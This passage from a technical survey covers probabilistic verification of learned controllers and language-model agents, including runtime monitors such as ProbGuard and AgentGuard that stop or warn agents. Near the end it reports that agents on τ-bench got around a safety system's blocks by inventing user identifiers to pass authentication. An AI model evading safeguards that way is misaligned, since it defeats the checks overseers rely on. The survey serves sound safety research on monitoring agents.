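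Sampling error and model error add up. A tester who estimates a 100-step probability to ±0.01 in a simulator with ε = 0.001 knows the real probability only to about ±0.105. Similarly, *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) fits a formula to simulated results for different parameter values, and proves that the simulation and fit tolerances add up.

The bound holds for every policy, so it also holds for the highest and lowest probability over all policies. But a policy optimised on the model can fall short of the true optimum by up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for a better one.

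The horizon also limits the effect of events that the tester has never seen. If an action causes no crash in 2,995 trials, its crash probability is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, so 100 uses can add at most 0.095 to the probability of a crash. Kueffner and colleagues point out that, without a horizon, no finite sample can give a general guarantee about reachability unless the tester knows which transitions exist or a lower bound on their probabilities.

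### Working with a set of possible models

A verifier can also account for the uncertainty directly by computing the best and worst results over a set of models. Interval MDPs, used earlier to abstract neural policies, can represent such a set, with intervals estimated from limited data. Volk and colleagues describe Storm's support for interval MDPs.

Robust MDPs generalise this idea to other sets of distributions. The usual description has an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the true distribution from the set. If the agent maximises its chance of success and nature minimises it, the backward recursion becomes

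xₖ(s) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions allowed for state s and action a. With intervals, the minimum is easy to find. The verifier gives every next state its lowest probability and then assigns what is left to the worst states first, up to their upper bounds.

Suppose a learner has watched 23,938 safe attempts. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, that is enough to estimate all three probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the estimates equal the true values, the worst case is 0.29 for Success, 0.11 for Failure and 0.60 for Start, and the best case is 0.31, 0.09 and 0.60. The ten-step success probability of "always safe" then lies between 0.669 and 0.715, so the learner cannot tell whether it meets a threshold of 0.7.

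Collecting that many attempts takes about 10,400 ten-step runs, whereas sampling the policy directly gives an interval of the same width after about 3,500. But the learner can reuse its learned model for other horizons, and for other policies once it also has data on the risky method.

The recursion works because nature can choose the distribution for each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. A weaker version lets nature choose separately for each state, but before seeing the agent's action. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), these two versions are in general the only ones that allow dynamic programming. Real uncertainties are often linked across states. A floor's unknown friction, for example, is the same in every state. Treating the states as independent still gives a valid guarantee, but a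 more pessimistic one. Keeping the link makes the problem NP-hard in general, as the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains.

### Whether nature chooses once or at every step

The set of models does not specify whether the transition probabilities in a state must stay the same each time the agent returns to it. The running example shows the difference if the agent no longer chooses the method. Suppose the agent makes an attempt each time it is in Choose, and the developer does not know whether the attempt follows the "safe" or the "risky" probabilities.

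If nature chooses once, the highest probability of success within ten steps is 0.692, the same as for an agent without a step counter. If nature can choose again at every visit, switching to the risky probabilities for the fifth attempt raises the maximum to 0.7176. With no time limit, switching does not raise the maximum, which is 0.75 in both cases.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that Iyengar, who introduced the distinction, showed that the two versions have the same value when the agent and nature both use memoryless policies in a rectangular model. A similar result holds for reachability in interval Markov chains. The example shows that these results do not extend to a finite horizon, where nature can gain by using the step count.

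The difference is easy to overlook because the backward recursion picks a new distribution in every round, which lets nature choose again each time. Adding the step count to the state has the same effect. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the infinite-horizon theory covers finite horizons when every period has its own copy of the states. But if nature chooses separately for each copy, it can choose differently at every step, even if it makes all those choices at the start.

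The right version depends on the source of the uncertainty. Nature should choose once if the unknown quantity is constant, such as a robot's mass, and at every step if it can change, such as wind or the behaviour of other drivers. Letting nature choose at every step is always safe, because it can still make the same choice each time. This version is also easier to compute. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's statement that finding the best policy is NP-hard when nature chooses only once.

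### Sampling the memory of a recurrent policy

A recurrent neural network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed so far. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that estimates how many of the possible hidden states lead to a bad action in a given situation.

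Most combinations of numbers can never occur as hidden states, so the method first has to identify those that can. During training, it records which hidden states occur in which situations and trains a classifier on these records. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the bad action.

The permitted error must cover both the classifier's mistakes and sampling error. For a total error of 5% with 99.9% confidence, Marzari and Marchesini allow 1% for the classifier's measured error rate, 2% for the uncertainty in that rate and 2% for the final count. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 10,400 examples to test the classifier and the same number of accepted hidden states to test the policy.

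The experiments tested ten trained policies per task. In the navigation tasks, the bad action was one that led to a collision. In the box-pushing tasks, where two agents had to push together, it was failing to push when in front of the box.

| Task | Hidden states with a bad action | Error margin (99% confidence) | Same estimate without the classifier | Slower exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
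| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1.42% | ±1.00 points | 23.87% | 1.44% in 223 s |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 13.37% | ±1.05 points | 21.24% | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 0.79% | ±2.61 points | 4.94% | Over 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 1.18% | ±1.76 points | – | – |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 1.73% | ±2.12 points | – | – |

The sampling took less than 0.05 seconds in each case. Without the classifier, most of the apparent violations on the smallest grid came from hidden states that cannot occur. In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero or several times higher. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations need far more samples. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn hidden states as on its test data.

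These percentages weight every feasible hidden state equally, although the agent may reach some often and others almost never, so they are not probabilities of failure within k steps. The method is more useful for locating bad actions, which on the 8 × 8 grid are concentrated in particular places near obstacles. To estimate the k-step collision probability, a tester can sample k-step runs of the policy with its memory switched on.

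### Verifying robot controllers by sampling

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, build the zero-failure rule into training. Their method, Curr-ES, produces a neural controller together with a region of starting states for which it has passed a statistical check. It works in four stages:

1. Start from a small region in which a simple linear controller is provably safe, assuming an approximate linear model of the robot.
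2. Train the neural controller on a limited set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
3. Simulate new random scenarios over a fixed horizon. If the controller breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward in any of them, add those scenarios to the training set and return to the second stage.
4. If no scenario fails, enlarge the region along one of its axes and repeat, until it cannot grow further in any direction.

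The check is meant to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios fail, and by the zero-failure rule, 459 runs without a failure are enough. The researchers applied the method to a cart that balances a pole and to a simulated quadrotor drone. They compared it with four controllers based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each controller broke a safety limit.

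| Controller | Cart, initial region | Cart, enlarged region | Drone, initial region | Drone, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with safety penalties | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

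The enlarged regions were 6.14 times the size of the initial one for the cart, whose state has four dimensions, and 224.04 times for the drone, whose state has twelve. If these factors measure volume, which the method tries to maximise, each axis grew by about 57% on average in both cases.

Curr-ES also used much more computing power than the other learned controllers. Its training took 2.46 hours for the cart and 14.33 hours for the drone on up to 1,000 processor cores, while the others took about 4 and 10 hours on a single core.

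The 0% entries mean that the check found no violation. The guarantee applies to the average over scenarios, so it would still hold if the controller always failed from 1% of the starting states. Repeated checking also weakens the guarantee. A controller that fails in just over 1% of scenarios has a nearly 1% chance of passing, so if a developer checked 50 such controllers, the probability that at least one passed would be about 0.4. The developer can guard against this by testing the final controller once more on fresh scenarios.

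The guarantee also does not cover differences between the simulator and the real robot, so Curcio and colleagues tested the controllers on hardware. Each run with the real cart lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. A version of Curr-ES trained with random noise in its observations and actions generally recovered fastest, and on the real drone it had the lowest tracking error, even in the wind of a powerful fan. The linear controller had a mathematical proof of safety but failed on the drone when the fan was on.

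The researchers also tested controllers from the first stage of training. These had passed the statistical check for the initial region, but the one trained without noise could not stabilise the pole, and neither of the two drone controllers completed its course in a second, more realistic simulator.

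## Agents built on language models

To verify a language-model agent over k steps, one must first define the agent's state. The model generates each token from the text in its context, which contains its instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The obvious choice of state is this entire history. A step is then either one token or one complete turn, and the horizon k limits the number of tokens or turns.

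If the state is the full history, the process is Markov because the state omits nothing from the past, but there are far too many states. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different texts of only five tokens. The history also grows with every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and two long runs almost never share one. A tester who records runs would see most states only once, too rarely to estimate their transition probabilities.

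A short summary of the agent's history can serve as the state. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a coding agent by facts such as whether it has written tests and whether they passed, and treats each tool call as an action. The same few summaries recur in every run, so a tester can estimate transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs. But if a summary leaves out something that affects the agent's next choice, the process is no longer Markov.

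### Merging two histories

Suppose a language-model agent carries out the running example. It tries the safe method first. If that returns it to Start, the failed attempt is in its history, so it switches to the risky method. It succeeds within four steps with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60.

A developer records many complete runs but logs only the four original states, which merges the first visit to Choose with the second. In 1,000 typical runs, the agent visits Choose 1,600 times. From there it goes to Success 600 times, to Failure 400 times and back to Start 600 times. The fitted chain therefore moves from Choose to Success with probability 0.375, to Failure with probability 0.25 and to Start with probability 0.375.

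| Horizon | True probability of success | Merged chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.516 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.568 |
| Unlimited | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The agent meets a requirement to succeed within four steps with probability at least 0.55, but the probability computed from the chain is below that threshold. The chain is wrong only about the timing of success. Over unlimited time it gives the correct probability, because a chain fitted to complete runs reproduces the average number of visits to each state, and therefore the share of runs that end in Success.

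Even the unlimited value is correct only from the start of a run. On the agent's second visit to Choose, its true probability of failure is 0.5, but the chain gives 0.4 for both visits. A monitor that uses this chain during a run would underestimate the risk at the second visit.

Adding "has already tried the safe method" to the state makes the process Markov again. The developer can instead add the step count, which gives each step its own transition probabilities. With enough data, the chain then gives the right success probability for every horizon, even if the summary omits something the agent remembers. The averaging argument is the same one used to prove that a step-counting policy can match any history-dependent one. But the developer needs more data, and predictions made during a run still average over different histories.

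### Checking text token by token

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep the full history and make the model smaller by ignoring unlikely text. Their tool, LLMChecker, takes a starting text, a maximum number of new tokens L, and a scoring function that turns any text into a whole number, such as a measure of sentiment. It then builds a tree:

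1. The root is the starting text. Each state stores the step number, the score of its text and a unique identifier, which keeps different texts with the same score apart.
2. In each state, the tool asks the language model for the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens.
3. Each token it keeps leads to a new state. All the others lead to a single final state, where generation stops.
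4. After L tokens, Storm computes the probability of a PCTL formula on the finished tree.

Let x be the probability of reaching the target in this tree, for example a text with a positive score, and let u be the probability of entering one of the final states for discarded tokens first. The discarded text might always reach the target or never reach it, so

x ≤ true probability ≤ x + u.

If the tool keeps a share of at least α at every step, u is at most 1 − αᴸ. This is the previous section's bound on model error, with 1 − α as the error per step. It grows quickly with the length of the text:

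| Share kept per token | 2 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.994 | > 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.672 | 0.893 | > 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.410 | 0.651 | > 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.634 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

If the limit of k tokens takes effect before the total reaches α, the unexplored probability can be larger still.

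Gross and colleagues first measured how concentrated the token probabilities are. Over 153 prompts, the Gemma models' three most likely tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same share. They then checked several small models from 2023 and 2024. The last column below gives 1 − αᴸ.

| Starting text | Property | Model | α, k, L | States | Result | Unexplored |
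|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Leans male | Gemma-2B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 16,913 | 0.0020 | 0.67 |
| "The player won because" | Leans male | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 | 0.67 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Closely matches the novel | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Closely matches the novel | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
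| "The exam was" | Positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 185 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| "The exam was" | Positive sentiment | Llama 2-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 690 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

These results are exact for the pruned tree but only lower bounds for the language model. The published results do not include the unexplored probability, although Storm could compute it from the same tree. The bounds are too wide to establish which model is more likely to reproduce the novel.

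One experiment shows how much pruning can change the result. For Gemma-2B and the first starting text, a two-token check with α = 0.9 and practically no limit on k gave 0.005. Allowing five tokens cannot lower the true probability, but the five-token check in the table, which pruned more heavily, gave 0.0020. The heavier pruning must therefore have removed more than half of the relevant probability.

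The method is also slow. For five tokens of text from Mistral-7B, building the tree took about 6.4 hours and checking it took another seven. An average agent turn in the software-engineering set-up described earlier has about 2,000 tokens. To keep the unexplored probability below 5% over that length, the tool would have to keep a share of about 0.99997 of the probability at each token, and the tree would be far too large to build. The method is better suited to very short outputs, such as the name of a tool. It would also be exact for a model that samples only from the tokens the tool keeps, if the tool rescaled their probabilities as the model does.

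### Learning a chain from an agent's runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use summaries instead, and predict danger while the agent is running. The latest version of their monitor, from 2026, works in three stages:

1. An expert lists yes-or-no conditions relevant to safety. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each possible combination of answers is a state.
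2. The developer records runs and counts the transitions between states. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on 31 times, a share of about 0.17. The method can also add one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that none has probability zero just because it never occurred in the data.
3. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

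The main property, "never enter an unsafe state", has no step bound, so the chain needs a safe final state, such as "task finished". If every state could lead to an unsafe one, the probability of staying safe forever would be zero from any starting state. Adding to the counts makes this more likely.

Some of the driving rules do have deadlines. For example, a car approaching a stop line at a yellow light must stop within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state, which starts at the yellow light and leads to a "violated" state if it runs out. This works like the time-augmented states described earlier, but counts from an event instead of the start of the run. The monitor then computes the probability of never entering "violated", again with no limit on the length of the drive. A finite horizon is optional.

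The method guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the learned probability is within ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, simple counting requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. Adding to the counts gives a stronger guarantee but requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household agent. This is impractical for driving, because the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of cycles and very small errors in the rare transitions have a very large effect.

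The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee does not cover their results. With 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a single estimated probability only to about ±0.25. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would hold only if the states are Markov. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this assumption as a primary threat to their results.

The monitor nevertheless made the household agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, much safer:

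| Monitor | θ | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At θ = 0.9, stopping the agent left at least 87% of tasks safe but incomplete. A warning prevented fewer unsafe actions but let the agent complete over four times as many tasks.

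The driving tests monitored conventional self-driving software, not a language model. With θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The false-alarm rate on safe drives rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7, which also gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

### Leaving the choice of tool open

AgentGuard learns an MDP instead of a Markov chain. It runs alongside the agent, logs every tool call as a transition between developer-defined states, and updates the transition probabilities as it goes. Storm checks the current model in the background. Koohestani motivates the tool with questions about failure within a given time or budget, but the example queries, such as the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of cycles to completion, have no step bound. Storm could compute bounded versions on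 the same model. The tool is a proof of concept. Koohestani illustrates it on a program-repair agent but doesn't report how accurate its predictions are.

An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so these queries describe the best possible choice of tools rather than the agent's own choice. In the running example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit to Choose eventually fails with probability 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, while the lowest failure probability over all policies is 0.25.

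This affects AgentGuard's successor, *TriCEGAR*, in which Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) suggest warning the developer when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the coin-tossing agent would never trigger the warning. A cautious monitor should instead use the maximum probability, or the probability of failure in the Markov chain that the agent's observed choices induce.

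TriCEGAR's main contribution is to choose the states automatically, because hand-written ones take effort and break when the agent changes. It records variables such as the number of files written, then builds a decision tree from the yes-or-no questions that best predict the agent's next tool call. Each leaf of the tree is a state. A leaf can still merge histories that lead to the same next action but carry different risks later.

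Koohestani and colleagues tested the method on an agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 with artificial anomalies. The method detected runs with an unusual length or balance of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. They suspect that some states cover too wide a range of behaviour. The method is meant to split such states automatically, but this feature has not been built yet.

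Other researchers derive states from recorded runs too. *ATLAS* (2026) has a language model propose the summary, then learns a probabilistic automaton from the runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines in milliseconds and uses them to predict an agent's next step and its failures, and to stop runs early. This suggests short summaries can capture much of an agent's behaviour. But a summary that predicts the next step well can still give a wrong k-step probability, as the merged chain does.

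### Success within a step budget

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates how likely an agent is to succeed within a given number of steps. Its example is a refund agent that succeeds on 72% of benchmark tasks, whose developers want to know how reliable it would be if it were allowed more steps. Its method, TraceToChain, fits an absorbing Markov chain, in which every run eventually reaches success or failure and stays there. The method turns each recorded step into a list of features, such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry, and groups similar steps into states. It then estimates the transition probabilities by counting the transitions between states, and computes the bounded reachability probability of success for any number of steps.

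For horizons no longer than the recorded runs, a tester can calculate the share of runs that succeed in time, without assuming the Markov property. The chain is useful for longer horizons and for estimating the effect of changing one transition, such as by adding a fallback tool. The chain limits only the number of steps, so a cost budget would require adding the cost so far to the state.

Before using a chain, the method tests it in two ways. The first test compares the predicted distribution of success times with the recorded one. The second checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. In simulations, the two tests together accepted all 30 data sets that came from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 in which the previous state mattered. The timing test alone would have accepted all 15 of the latter.

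The merged chain from the running example shows why the timing test is also needed. The agent always enters Choose from Start, so the previous state does not indicate which visit it is, and the second test would accept the chain. The timing test would reject it with about 100 successful runs, but 50 would usually be too few.

The main experiment generated 400 runs for each of seven simulated agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and compared the chain's predictions with the other half. Over horizons of up to 50 steps, the largest difference between the predicted and observed probability of success was 0.053. With 200 test runs per framework, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 0.1, so the experiment could not have shown a better fit.

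However, the simulated runs came from absorbing Markov chains, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a chain from noisy data, but not that real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on real runs from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work, because those tests require consistent data on each step.

### How common such checks are

Probabilistic checking of language-model agents is still rare. Dantas and colleagues found that only one of the 38 studies they reviewed, ProbGuard, used probabilistic models, while 13 used temporal logic. They name AgentGuard as the only other example of probabilistic model checking for agent plans. They also report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than long software tasks require.

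The count is somewhat too low. When the reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed, including AgentGuard. TriCEGAR and TraceToChain are not among the 38 studies either.

A different kind of probabilistic check appeared in June 2026, after the original search. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) covers security rules that rely on imperfect detectors, such as a filter for personal data. Its method computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the detectors' errors are correlated. Suppose a leak requires two filters to fail, each with probability 0.01. The probability of a leak is 0.0001 if the failures are independent, but 0.01 if both filters miss the same cases. On benchmarks for agents that use a command line or other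 tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

### When a learned model stops being valid

A learned chain describes one agent in one setting. Koohestani and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can shift when its prompt, tools or environment change. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their starting text with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", the probability of male-leaning text changed considerably. If a model update changes each step's distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation, a 50-step probability can change by up to 0.39 under the previous section's bound.

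A change of users can have the same effect even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the recorded runs contain equal numbers of both. The learned chain gives a success probability of 0.60. If 80% of later tasks are hard, the true probability is 0.42. The mixture also violates the Markov assumption, since an agent that has already made several unsuccessful attempts is probably working on a hard task.

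Interventions change the agent's behaviour too. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. A chain learned before the blocking began would not contain these routes.

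ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it during monitoring. AgentGuard keeps learning, but its estimates can be slow to reflect a change if they include old data. If an agent failed in 100 of its first 1,000 runs and an update raises its failure rate to 30%, the average over all runs is still about 12% after 100 new ones. The developer can discard the old runs or give less weight to them, but the estimate then becomes less precise.

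An MDP separates the agent's choices from their outcomes, but changing the language model can alter both. When the actions are just types of tool, the outcomes also depend on what the model writes. For instance, the probability that a test passes depends on the quality of the code under test. So even if only the language model changes, the developer can't assume that the old outcome probabilities still hold and relearn only the choices.
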